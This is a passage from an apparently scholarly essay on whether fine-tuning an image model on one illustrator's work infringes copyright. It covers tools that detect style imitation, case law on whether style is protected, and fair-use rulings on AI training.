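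In the older models tested, an artist's name had less effect as the prompt got longer or included more artists. For SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, the average similarity between images generated with and without the artist's name in the prompt was 0.57 for simple prompts and 0.74 for complex ones, where 1 would mean no difference. Users often combine artists. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney, 14.7 percent named one artist and 10.8 percent named several. The more names a user combines, the harder it is to trace the result to any of them. Data attribution was worse at identifying the artist named in the prompt than programs that compare styles.

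Those programs are also less accurate on some kinds of art. The scores in *Opt-In Art* come from the Contrastive Style Descriptor, or CSD, a network trained to recognise similar styles. *StyleDecoupler* (Jia, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) tested how often the picture that each program rated closest to a given artwork was a correct match. CSD got 66.4 percent right for Realist paintings from WikiArt, but only 37.8 percent for Chinese art and 44.4 percent for children's illustration in a newer collection. The paper's own method scored 67.6 percent on the children's illustrations. All 17 artists in *Opt-In Art* came from WikiArt, where CSD works better. For a working illustrator like Mengert, a low CSD score would be poor evidence that a model had failed to imitate her.

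### Detecting a single-artist model

Kalu published the name of the artist whose pictures he had used. Someone who wants to avoid trouble can withhold the name, and the artist then has to work out from the images alone whether a model learned from her pictures.

*ArtistAuditor* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for an artist who can send prompts to a suspect model but cannot see its weights or training data. A small network learns to score the artist's own pictures near 1 and other people's near −1. The artist then generates 20 images with the suspect model and scores them with the network. If the average score is above zero, or a statistical test finds it significantly above zero, the tool classifies the model as trained on the artist's work.

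Across three base models and two art collections, the tool was right 85 to 97 percent of the time. The false positive rate, meaning the share of artists it wrongly reported as copied, ranged from zero to 26 percent and was highest for SDXL with artists from WikiArt. Du and colleagues suspect that SDXL's developers had already used some of the same artworks to train the base model. If so, some of the false positives would reflect real copying, but by the base model's developers rather than the fine-tuner, and the tool cannot distinguish the two.

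An artist also may not know which of her pictures someone used to fine-tune a model. When the researchers gave the tool different pictures by the same artist, accuracy fell from 95 to 73 percent on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only from 93 to 91 percent on another model, Kandinsky. All the errors on Stable Diffusion were missed cases, not false accusations. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 15 or more artists at once and found that adding artists made detection harder, so a model fine-tuned on a single artist may be easier to detect.

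*StyleSentinel* (Chen, Wang and Lu, 2025) addresses a harder case, where the artist has found one suspicious image and knows nothing about the model that made it. The program converts each of the artist's pictures into a list of numbers that describes its style, learns a boundary around those lists, and counts a new image as a match if it falls inside. With the threshold set to allow 1 percent false positives, the program caught 86 to 95 percent of imitations. That fell to 79 to 86 percent when the imitator had fine-tuned a model with DreamBooth on entirely different pictures by the artist. In the same one-image test, ArtistAuditor caught 47 to 68 percent.

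A 1 percent false positive rate matters when imitations are rare. Suppose an artist checks 10,000 images from a website, and 100 of them imitate her. A program that catches 90 percent of imitations with 1 percent false positives would flag 90 imitations and 99 innocent images. The real false positive rate could be higher, because the innocent images in the test were in unrelated styles. A defendant would point to illustrators who work in a similar style, whose images are much harder to distinguish from imitations.

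Marking pictures before publication avoids the problem of similar styles. In *SpectralCanary*, Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) blend the same faint image into every picture in a collection, then look for traces of it in a suspect model's output. On average, their method detected the mark in 91.1 percent of generated images at a 1 percent false positive rate. They tested it on a set of Pokémon pictures rather than one artist's work, and it cannot help with pictures already online without the mark. Three earlier marking methods did badly in Chen and colleagues' one-image tests, and two of them were close to useless in most settings.

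### Why a copyright claim does not need a percentage

Proving that a model trained on an artist's pictures does not prove infringement, although some of the research uses the terms interchangeably. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025), for example, presents a method for measuring a picture's influence on a model by how much the model's output changes when that picture is included in or left out of the training set. This can help an artist show that someone used her work, which is the "actual copying" part of an infringement claim, but it cannot show that an output took protected expression from it.

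The test for copyright infringement sets no minimum amount of influence. It does not depend on what fraction of the training data was the artist's work or how highly her picture ranks among the influences on an image.

Mixing many artists' work in the training data makes it harder to prove that an output infringes. If a base model learned from 191 million artworks, its developer can argue that a resemblance to one illustration came from someone else's picture, or from features that thousands of pictures share. That argument is much weaker for the maker of a single-artist model. But neither a high style score nor a positive result from a detection tool proves that an output is substantially similar to a particular work.

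Training involves copying an artist's work whether or not an image can be traced back to that artist. A developer who downloads one of Mengert's illustrations along with 600 million other pictures has copied the whole illustration, just as Kalu did, though the other pictures may affect whether the copying was fair use.

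## When imitating a style copies protected expression

Nearly all the pictures people generate with Kalu's model are new compositions, so whether they infringe depends mostly on whether Mengert's style can count as protected expression, and Kalu thought it could not.

### The view that style is free to all

Many copyright lawyers would have told Kalu the same thing. In Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* (2025), Angela Dunning, who represented Meta in a suit over AI training, calls it well established that copyright cannot protect style. The argument rests on the distinction between ideas and expression. Pointillism, for example, is a method of building a picture from small dots of colour. If the first pointillist had owned that method, other painters would have needed his permission to use it until 70 years after his death.

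Sobel collects the cases that people cite for the view that copyright does not protect style. In Williams v. 3DExport (2020), a federal court in Michigan rejected a plaintiff's claim to own a copyright in "the anime art style". In Yankee Candle v. Bridgewater Candle (2001), a federal appeals court refused to protect a candle maker's style of photography. In Judith Ripka Designs v. Preville (1996), a New York court wrote that copyright laws "do not protect styles, but only particular original designs". When a group of visual artists sued Stability AI in 2023, the defence relied on the same rule.

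These decisions are narrower than the slogan. Anime is a genre with thousands of artists. The "style" in Yankee Candle was the use of a photograph that filled the label to its edges. A court can refuse to let one company own borderless labels without deciding anything about how one illustrator combines line, colour, faces and light.

### Style as a combination of choices

Sobel starts his reply by noting that people use "style" for a whole genre, for one artist's manner and for the look of a single work. The slogan is plainly true only of genres. He uses the word to mean the cumulative effect of many expressive choices by a particular artist. A viewer can see that effect without being able to name its parts. Nobody needs the word "sfumato" to notice that the Mona Lisa looks different from Seurat's *A Sunday on La Grande Jatte*.

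Courts can treat a combination of elements as protected expression even when nobody can own any of the elements singly, and they apply this rule to all kinds of work. In Three Boys Music v. Bolton (2000), an appeals court upheld a finding of infringement based on a combination of five musical elements, none of which copyright would have covered alone. Similarly, any illustrator may use a certain palette, a soft brush or a way of drawing eyes, but one picture's particular combination of them may be protected. If viewers mean that combination when they refer to the picture's style, copying the style can infringe.

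Sobel thinks lawyers often use "style" as a label for whatever a court has declined to protect, which makes the slogan that copyright doesn't protect style true by definition and useless as a guide. Judges in the same case can disagree about the label. In the dispute over the song "Blurred Lines" (Williams v. Gaye, 2018), the majority ruled for Marvin Gaye's family and wrote that it was not letting anyone copyright a musical style, while the dissenting judge wrote that it was.

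He claims only to describe what courts have done, and he grants that there are powerful arguments for narrower protection.

### Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures

His best example is a 1987 federal case in New York. Saul Steinberg had drawn a New Yorker cover that showed the world as a self-absorbed Manhattanite sees it. City blocks fill the foreground, with the Hudson River behind them. The rest of the United States is a beige rectangle, and Japan, Russia and China are specks on the horizon. Columbia Pictures then advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that imitated the cover.

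The two pictures differed in content and layout. Columbia's artist drew Manhattan from the opposite side, added the film's main characters and included landmarks that Steinberg had left out. Steinberg also could not own the idea of a map that shrinks everything beyond the viewer's neighbourhood.

The two pictures shared many smaller decisions. Both looked down across the edge of Manhattan and a river to the world beyond, and both showed distant places in almost no detail. Their handwritten lettering matched, as did the colours and technique of the horizon. The court thought that many of the building fronts, windows, cars and signs "could be mistaken for one another". It saw a "striking stylistic relationship" at first glance and held that this mattered because "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". It granted Steinberg summary judgment, a win without trial, because no reasonable jury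 could have found otherwise.

Imitating a manner of drawing can count toward infringement even if the copyist traces nothing, but the case doesn't establish that the manner alone is enough, because the poster also took the cover's structure, with its high viewpoint, river and shrinking world. If Columbia had instead commissioned a portrait of the film's hero in Steinberg's sketchy line, the court would have had little to compare except the line. The decision also came from a trial court, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

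Realistic pictures have received less protection. In Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange (1978), a wildlife artist had signed over the copyright in his painting of a cardinal and then painted a similar one. The appeals court found no infringement. It reasoned that the copyright in an accurate painting of a bird is weak because the artist has few choices, while an Impressionist's personal effect is easier for viewers to separate from the subject. Sobel agrees with the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet that the court mistook a convention for reality, since no living cardinal is flat, shadowless and set against pure white. Still, the court's reasoning would help an illustrator like Mengert, whose characters are plainly not realistic.

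### How a court compares two pictures

US courts mostly use variants of two tests for substantial similarity. Under Arnstein v. Porter (1946), from the federal appeals court that covers New York, experts may help establish whether the defendant copied at all. The court then asks whether the defendant took so much of what pleases a lay audience that the copying was improper. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, set out its version in a 1977 case against McDonald's. It uses an "extrinsic" test, which compares elements of the works that experts can list, and an "intrinsic" test, which relies on an ordinary person's overall response.

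A plaintiff in California, where Mengert lives, has to pass both the extrinsic and intrinsic tests. A judge can end a case on the extrinsic test, while a jury usually decides the intrinsic one.

Style is hard to protect under the extrinsic test because, once an expert has broken it into its elements, those elements may be colours, textures and techniques that anyone may use. Judges also admit that they find pictures harder to break down than books, which divide fairly easily into plot, characters, setting and dialogue. Judge Jon Newman has written that nobody can separate a picture into neat layers of abstraction the way a reader can with a text. Judge Lewis Kaplan, ruling on a photograph in 2005, doubted that the idea in a work of art is really distinct from its expression. Sobel observes that image models are good at the kinds of resemblance that people can see but struggle to describe.

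The Ninth Circuit may yet change its intrinsic test. In Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg, a photographer sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D over a tattoo she based on his portrait of Miles Davis, and the jury sided with her. Debevoise's *Copyright’s Big Year* (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the verdict, but that judges writing separately sharply questioned the test, which could lead a larger panel to reconsider it. Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026) still included the case.

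Dropping the intrinsic test could help or hurt artists. An artist whose best evidence is an overall resemblance would lose the stage that suits her best. But jurors at that stage may fail to see the resemblance, and no expert can persuade them otherwise.

### One picture or a whole body of work

Copyright claims usually concern a single picture, although an artist's style usually appears across many. The statute refers to a "work" in the singular, so the standard approach is to compare the defendant's picture with a particular picture by the plaintiff.

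In Hayuk v. Starbucks (2016), a New York court dismissed a painter's copyright claim over advertisements that she said resembled several of her paintings taken together. Hayuk's paintings arrange bright colours in triangles, quadrilaterals and circles. She alleged that an advertising agency working for Starbucks had approached her about a campaign and that she had declined. Starbucks ran advertisements with similar arrangements of bright colours. The court required her to show substantial similarity to a particular painting, and suggested that otherwise she was complaining about the copying of her style or ideas.

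Sobel answers that decisions like this come from trial courts, and that no appeals court has endorsed them in an opinion that binds later judges. He adds that courts do look across several works when the subject is a character or a series. In 1995 a California court held that James Bond was a protected character, with traits developed over sixteen films. It blocked a Honda commercial in which a tuxedoed man escapes a grotesque villain by car, without finding that the commercial was substantially similar to any one film. In Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing (1998), which concerned a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, an appeals court added up the copying from all 84 episodes the book drew on.

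But the *Seinfeld* episodes formed a continuing series with the same characters, which the works in a portfolio usually do not, and the court remarked that a defendant who took fragments from 84 unrelated programmes would have had a stronger defence. A more recent New York ruling made a similar distinction. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), the court agreed to consider several drafts of an unpublished novel together because they followed a common story template. It analysed a later and very different draft separately, and found no support for treating all of a novel's unfinished drafts as a single work. If drafts of one novel can be too different to consider together, illustrations that Mengert made for separate clients probably are as well.

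Sobel imagines a painter with 500 canvases, mostly portraits. Someone uses an image model to make a new portrait in her manner, and it is not substantially similar to any one painting. On a straightforward reading of the law, he says, the new portrait does not infringe. But if she had also published all 500 paintings in a book, and a user got an identical image by asking for page 501, a jury could find the image substantially similar to the book, which is also a work. The painter's rights would then depend on whether she had collected her paintings in a book. Sobel takes this as a reason to put less weight on where one work ends and another begins.

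But he assumes the point in dispute, which is that an image can be close enough to a book of paintings to infringe its copyright without being close to any painting in it. To show that this is possible, he compares the book to a phrase just long enough for copyright, no part of which would qualify by itself. The comparison is weak because every painting in the book would qualify by itself.

### The Mengert pictures under each view

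Sobel prints four of Mengert's illustrations beside four images from Kalu's model. The model's images share brushwork, colour and rounded shapes with hers, but each has its own composition. On the common view, anyone may use those shared features, so the images are lawful however many of them people make.

Sobel thinks a court should look beyond an image's subject. He imagines a user who asks the model for a princess in an airport and adds "holliemengert artstyle". Mengert has probably never drawn an airport, but the user added her name to get everything else in the image, and some of that may be a protected combination of elements. Sobel does not conclude that any of the four images infringes. He writes that if someone asked him why they resemble Mengert's work, he could not offer much better than "they just do".

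That answer would not win a case. Mengert, or whichever client owns the picture, would have to choose one illustration and one generated image and list their specific similarities, as in Steinberg, such as the angle, the treatment of the background and the way a face is lit. A score from a style-similarity program would not replace that list. The plaintiff would also have to show that the combination was Mengert's own rather than common among illustrators who work in animation.

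Her own comments to Baio would count against her. She recognised the surface features in the model's images but thought it had missed the character design. A court is most likely to treat those surface features as free for anyone to use, and character design is usually where an illustrator's claim to protected expression is strongest.

The claim would be stronger if an image came out close to one of the 32 training pictures, which can happen when someone trains a model for too long or sets a LoRA's strength too high. The pose and framing would then match along with the style, as the viewpoint did in Steinberg. She would probably lose a claim over the model's typical images.

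### Hachette and EVOX

Two disputes have since raised the issue in court, though neither concerns a single-artist model. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, made covers for ten Sandra Brown novels under contract with the publisher Hachette. *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (Weld, 2025) reports that he sued in June 2025 over newer covers, which he said the company had used AI to derive from his art. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI*, he thought Hachette had taken an overall "look and feel", including Brown's name in large sans-serif letters and a cleaner, more unified design than her earlier covers had. The law firm expected him to have difficulty because large type and a sleek look do not qualify for protection by themselves, but it said a specific arrangement of layout, composition, colour and lettering could.

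In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the case because Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) reports that he can still appeal.

AI was a minor part of this case, though much of the coverage treated it as an AI case. Plagiarism Today found that Santora had mentioned AI once in his original complaint, as an example of a technique Hachette might have used. Hachette replied that its own designers had made the covers. The judge could dismiss the claim without deciding whether Hachette had used AI, because an infringing cover has to be similar to the original whether a person or a program made it.

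EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI and several other companies in a federal court in California. It says that about 104,000 of its car photographs were in the LAION collections that Stability used to train Stable Diffusion. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises the motions that three defendants filed on 12 October. On outputs, Stability argues that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look" consisting of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting, and that this look is not expression.

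Stability has a good argument if those three features are all that the images share with EVOX's photographs. The features resemble the borderless label in Yankee Candle. The manufacturer, not the photographer, designed the car, so a court that followed Franklin Mint would see few choices left for copyright to cover. A fixed method for shooting 104,000 cars the same way also looks a lot like a "procedure", which section 102(b) excludes. This result is awkward for anyone who wants copyright protection to depend on traceability, because a rigidly consistent look is probably among the easiest for a model to learn and for a viewer to recognise.

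EVOX's position would be stronger if it could show a generated image that matched one of its photographs in angle, reflections, shadow and crop, because courts protect a photographer's combination of such choices. The hearing is due on 11 January 2027. The judge may never reach the question of the "look", because Stability also argues that its training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late and that users, not the company, generate the images.

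### What wider protection would cost

If a court did hold that Mengert's look was protected across all her work, the ruling would be hard to confine to software. Sobel himself argues that infringement depends on what a copyist takes, not on whether she uses a paintbrush or a photocopier. An illustrator who learned to paint like Mengert by studying her portfolio would then be in the same position as Kalu's users. Most artists learn partly by imitation, so many would have reason to worry about claims from the artists they learned from.

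If copyright covered style, artists could lose control of their own. The painter in Franklin Mint had signed away the copyright in one painting of a cardinal, and the dispute arose because he painted another. Mengert's clients own many of the pictures in Kalu's set. If copyright also covered the style of those pictures, a company like Disney could try to stop her from drawing in the style that got her hired.

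*Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, raises a related concern about combining works: the longer the series, the more the owner's copyright covers, and the less room there is for anyone else. The Bond ruling supports this concern. Sobel thinks the court let the studio block a commercial that merely brought Bond to mind, and he calls the decision unfortunate. He defends only the method of looking across films, because the ruling would have been just as wrong if every similarity had come from a single film. That is a fair point, but in practice, the more works a plaintiff can draw on, the easier it is to assemble a list of similarities.

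Another problem is that the test for infringement is unpredictable. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1960 that it was "of necessity vague" and that decisions had to be ad hoc. Sobel calls it notoriously erratic, and nothing in his account would make it less so. Vague rules tend to favour whichever side can afford the longer case. An artist with a modest income cannot easily pay to find out whether a jury will see the similarity she sees, and neither can a hobbyist who has received a threatening letter from her lawyer.

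If courts keep comparing one work with one work, these costs stay small and most style copies stay lawful. Sobel's example of the 500 paintings has that result when the painter has no book. His article shows that makers of single-artist models cannot assume that copying a style is always lawful. On his account, the artist has a claim over the occasional image that comes too close to a particular picture, but little recourse against a steady supply of images that don't.

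### Protecting style by other routes

Some writers want to close that gap by changing the law or borrowing from other parts of it. Yi (2026), in *When Style Becomes Substance*, proposes treating an artist's style as the U.S. Code treats buildings. An architect's copyright covers a building's overall form and "the arrangement and composition of spaces and elements", but not standard features such as arches and columns, or a category such as art deco. Under Yi's proposal, Van Gogh might have owned his way of combining swirling brushstrokes and vivid colour, but not the brushstrokes or the colour themselves.

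The analogy to architecture supports less protection for artists than Yi hopes. An architect's copyright covers the design of one building, and a rival may put up a different building in the same style. Painters already have equivalent protection, since the rule about combinations protects the arrangement of elements in a particular picture. To protect a style that runs through hundreds of pictures, Congress would have to give artists a right that architects do not have.

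Yi also draws on an argument by Mark Lemley, who expects people working with AI to supply ideas while the AI supplies the expression. If so, copyright would protect expression, which had become easy to produce, but not the ideas, which were scarce. This may be a reason for Congress to rethink the rule, but it seems less likely to persuade a judge, who has to apply section 102(b) as it stands.

Artists may also have a claim under trademark law, which protects trade dress, the look by which buyers recognize who made a product. In Romm Art Creations v. Simcha International (1992), a New York court temporarily barred a company from selling artworks in the distinctive style of a series called "Women in Cafés". A court in Georgia took the opposite approach in Leigh v. Warner Bros. (1998). Trade dress would in any case cover only some imitations, because a claim usually depends on whether buyers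 are likely to be confused about the source. Someone who openly sells generated pictures as his own might take the artist's customers without confusing anyone.

Yi also proposes using the right of publicity, a state-law right against unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity. The Ninth Circuit has read it broadly. It let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement that imitated her voice without using her name or picture, and let the television presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over a robot in a wig and gown. Yi argues that a recognisable artistic style is also part of an artist's identity. Neither case involved a style of drawing, though, and the right depends on the identity having commercial value. That makes it a better fit for a painter whose work the public recognises at sight than for an illustrator like Mengert, whose pictures many people know from her clients'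 books and films without knowing who drew them.

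## Whether the law lets someone copy one artist's works to train a model

Kalu copied 32 whole illustrations before his model produced any images, and his defence for those copies would be fair use. The difference between training on one artist and training on millions matters most here, because courts consider why someone copied and how the copying affected the market.

### The rulings so far

Courts have ruled on AI training in cases about books and legal summaries, so anyone applying fair use to a single-artist image model has to argue by analogy.

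In Bartz v. Anthropic (June 2025), Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in Northern California held that Anthropic could train its Claude language models on books it had acquired lawfully, but that building a library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a similar suit over its Llama models. But he warned, according to PYMNTS, that AI training would fail the fair use test "in many circumstances". Bruni's *Training on Trial*, a comparison of the two cases, points out that the authors who sued Anthropic never alleged that Claude's output was substantially similar to their books.

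On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first appeals court to rule. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), it held that copying Westlaw headnotes to train Ross's program was not fair use. Westlaw is Thomson Reuters's legal research service, and its headnotes are short summaries, written by its editors, of the points of law in a court opinion. According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion, Ross set out to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and Ross trained its program on the memos to match lawyers' questions to passages from court opinions. The trial judge held that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes.

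Ross's program returned passages from existing opinions and did not write new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized it was not deciding a generative AI case. Still, Ross, like Kalu but unlike Anthropic and Meta, trained on one owner's material for a product that served that owner's customers.

### Why the copying happened

Fair use depends partly on whether the copier had a different purpose from the original creator. The leading case is Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. In 1984 the magazine Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made a series of pictures from the portrait. When Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed a different picture from the series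 to Condé Nast, Vanity Fair's publisher, for the cover of a commemorative magazine. The foundation received $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning, but the Court held that this was not enough. Goldsmith licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines running stories about him, and the foundation was doing much the same with Warhol's picture. When two uses share a purpose and the later one is commercial, the copier usually needs some further justification, such as commenting on the original. The Court ruled only on the licence to Condé Nast and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make the series or a museum could show it, so the same copying can be fair for one use and unfair for another.

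Fine-tuning on one illustrator's pictures to make more illustrations looks hard to defend under this reasoning. Mengert's clients buy pictures that tell stories to children, and people who type her name into Kalu's model may well want pictures that do the same. A fine-tuner also struggles to justify choosing her work, because he uses it for its style, not to comment on it or to show a network what a princess looks like. Stable Diffusion's developers needed a vast number of pictures, but their model would have been much the same without hers.

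The U.S. Copyright Office drew a similar contrast in its 2025 report, concluding that training on a large and diverse collection will often be transformative, while fine-tuning usually narrows what a model does and may bring its purpose closer to that of the original works. Copyright Alliance's *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Report on Generative AI Training* explains that the Office considers how a model is ultimately used and places different uses on a scale from less to more transformative. The Office considers training on a specific type of work to make content for the same audience modestly transformative at best, as when a model learns from sound recordings to generate new ones. Using the model to remove distortion from recordings would be more transformative.

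But that example concerns a whole type of work, not one creator. By the same reasoning, a base model used mainly to make illustrations also shares a purpose with the illustrations in its training data. Base models and single-artist models do differ in purpose, but only by degree. Developers of base models can point to other uses, such as editing photographs and designing products, but the maker of a LoRA called "holliemengert" cannot.

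Someone who fine-tunes a model on an artist's work might argue that courts should judge the training separately from the pictures people later make with the model. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) made this argument about language models in a statement filed on 1 September 2026 in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. The department claimed a strong national interest in whether training on written works is fair use. According to Sag, a copyright scholar, it argued that training is highly transformative and that courts should consider any infringing outputs separately.

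Separating training from outputs is fairly natural for a model with thousands of uses, but much less so for a single-artist model, which nobody would train except to get the outputs. The Third Circuit rejected a similar argument from Ross. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's view that training was only an "intermediate step" toward a competing research service, which made the use "minimally transformative at best".

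### Copying a picture to get at its style

The best argument for the fine-tuner comes from older cases about video games. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), Accolade copied Sega's game programs in full to work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use, because copying was the only way to reach functional parts of the code that copyright did not protect. It did so even though Accolade's games competed with Sega's. A fine-tuner could similarly argue that he copied Mengert's illustrations temporarily, took only the style, and made new pictures with it.

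The comparison has two weaknesses. Accolade could not read Sega's code without copying it, whereas anyone can see Mengert's palette in a picture. A person can learn to work in her manner by looking and practicing, and the network's copies save him that effort. The Copyright Office also distinguished the software cases. Accolade needed its copies to get past a technical barrier to competition, and in the Office's view, training a model on images to generate similar expressive images does more than that.

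The argument also assumes that style, like a software interface, is unprotected by copyright. If Sobel is right that some of what people call style is a protected combination of choices, the fine-tuner extracted expression along with ideas, and Sega would not cover that part. The comparison is strongest for a general technique, such as flat colour with thick outlines, and weakest for a set of pictures that all show the same character.

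Some single-artist training is easier to defend legally. The detection tools that help artists find imitations also learn from one artist's pictures, but not to supply illustrations. Ren and colleagues trained adapters on individual painters to study how much art a base model needs. A researcher who does this and never releases the files is in a much better legal position than a company selling them. Kalu's position is in between because he charged nothing but released his model under an open licence.

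Mengert herself might need a fair use defence. If she trained a model on her portfolio to speed up her own work, she would be copying pictures that Disney and other clients own. Her purpose would be the same as that of Kalu's users, so a court that denied them fair use would find it hard to grant it to her.

### Creative works, copied whole

The nature of the works makes little difference between the two kinds of model. Illustrations are creative, which counts against anyone who copies them. A base model's training set also includes many less creative product photographs and diagrams, which helps the developer slightly overall, but a court hearing Mengert's claim would still look at her pictures. In Ross, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought the low creativity of headnotes favoured Ross, but Ross still lost.

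Both kinds of training also use whole pictures. Judges measure the amount copied against the purpose, so a developer with a transformative purpose can copy entire works. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted complete copies of books on that ground. But if imitating Mengert doesn't justify the copying, using whole pictures makes a fine-tuner's case worse. It probably doesn't matter that the 32 pictures are a larger share of her life's work than of Stable Diffusion's data, because section 107 compares the portion copied with "the copyrighted work as a whole", and each illustration is a separate work.

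How much of the copied work the public can see also matters. Bibas counted it in Ross's favor that its users never saw a headnote. A company that runs a base model on its own servers can filter out near-copies, but someone who releases a LoRA can't, and a user who turns up the LoRA's strength may reproduce poses and subjects from the training pictures.

### Lost sales and lost licences

The effect on the market usually decides these cases, and the artist's loss can take three forms. A model might produce near-copies that replace a particular picture, which every judge would count as harm. Someone who fine-tunes a model might avoid paying a licence fee for the training. The model might also fill the market with new pictures that compete with the artist's without copying any of them.

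Both California judges refused to count lost licence fees for training, largely because the argument is circular. An owner can charge only for a use that needs permission, so a fee cannot prove that permission is needed. The Third Circuit took a different view of headnotes. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes its finding that the market for licensing them as AI training text "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had already trained its own search tool on them. Bruni warns against counting purely speculative markets and against dismissing new ones too quickly.

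Licensing one artist's work is far more practical than licensing billions of pictures. A common objection to requiring permission for base models is that no developer could find and pay millions of owners. A fine-tuner knows whose work he wants and can ask that artist directly. Alan Kenny, the artist in the study by Ren and colleagues, agreed to the training. The Copyright Office thought unlicensed training is harder to excuse where owners and developers can make deals than where no licensing market can work.

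Mengert says she would have refused, but she may still have had a market to lose. In Castle Rock, the case about the *Seinfeld* trivia book, the programme's owner had shown little interest in publishing trivia books, and the appeals court held that the law must respect that choice. If training licences are a market that owners control, owners can stay out of it, and the fine-tuner cannot use their refusal as an excuse. But the circularity problem remains, and a California court following Bartz or Kadrey would probably not count the lost fee.

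### Dilution

In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office adopted the theory of market dilution, which counts competition from new works as market harm, though it admitted that it was entering "uncharted territory". For example, if AI systems produce thousands of romance novels, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the systems learned from, even if none of the new books copies an old one. The Office added that models can harm a creator's market by generating work similar in style to the works they trained on. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training* notes that the Office took this view even though copyright does not protect style.

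Alsup rejected the theory in Bartz, writing that copyright does not exist to protect authors against competition. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI*).

Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren failed because teaching a class to write is very different from building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with almost no effort. He expected the harm to vary by type of work. Famous authors might lose little, but a flood of machine-written mysteries could keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing. Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely argued this point and had no evidence for it. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That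 Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, a law firm's summary, describes his opinion as a roadmap for future plaintiffs.

His distinction between famous and emerging authors suits the artists whom fine-tuning affects most, who are good enough to imitate but not well known. A single-artist model also solves the problem of proving causation. An illustrator who blames a base model has to show that training on her pictures contributed to the flood of competing images, and removing her pictures from the training data would probably change nothing. Without the 32 pictures Kalu used, his model would not produce imitations of Mengert.

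But dilution depends on volume, and one style LoRA might generate a few hundred pictures, which would hardly flood the market for children's illustration. An illustrator would have to define her market narrowly, as the market for pictures like hers, and a judge might reply that nobody has a market in a style.

### The argument against fair use for author-specific models

Two computer and information scientists and a leading copyright scholar make the most direct argument for treating models fine-tuned on one author's works differently from general models. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) conclude that fine-tuning a model on one author's works and using it to emulate that author should not be fair use. They think a general model trained on that author's books along with many others has a stronger claim to fair use.

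The researchers' argument combines purpose and market effect. Whoever fine-tunes a model on one author copies all of that author's work to produce more writing of the same kind for the same readers. In their experiment, readers preferred such a model's imitations to those of trained human writers. When the researchers only prompted general models to imitate an author, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. They treat these results as direct evidence about the market, and the results mean that the competitive advantage comes from copying that one author's books.

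The experiment is less direct than that, however, because the human competitors were also imitators. Readers compared a machine's imitation of, say, Margaret Atwood with a graduate's, and the experiment did not test whether they would buy fewer of Atwood's novels. The result also concerns short passages of prose and may not carry over to pictures that a client commissions for a particular book.

A legal line drawn at fine-tuning may also be hard to keep. The language models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested imitated badly until they were fine-tuned. Image models are already moving past the need for fine-tuning, with systems such as i2L and base models that accept a reference picture. If a general model can imitate an artist as well as a fine-tuned one, a rule against fine-tuning would miss much of the imitation. Their conclusion would hold up better if courts emphasized the words "used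 to emulate", so that it covered anyone who copies an artist's pictures to get imitations, whatever tool they use. A developer who copied the same pictures to train a general base model could then still claim fair use.

### Whether competition in a style counts

The counterargument is that copyright doesn't protect style, so it doesn't protect an artist from losing customers to someone who works in the same style. A rival who paints like Mengert can lawfully take her customers. If a court rejects a fair use defense because a model takes her customers in the same way, it indirectly gives her the control over her style that copyright law denies her.

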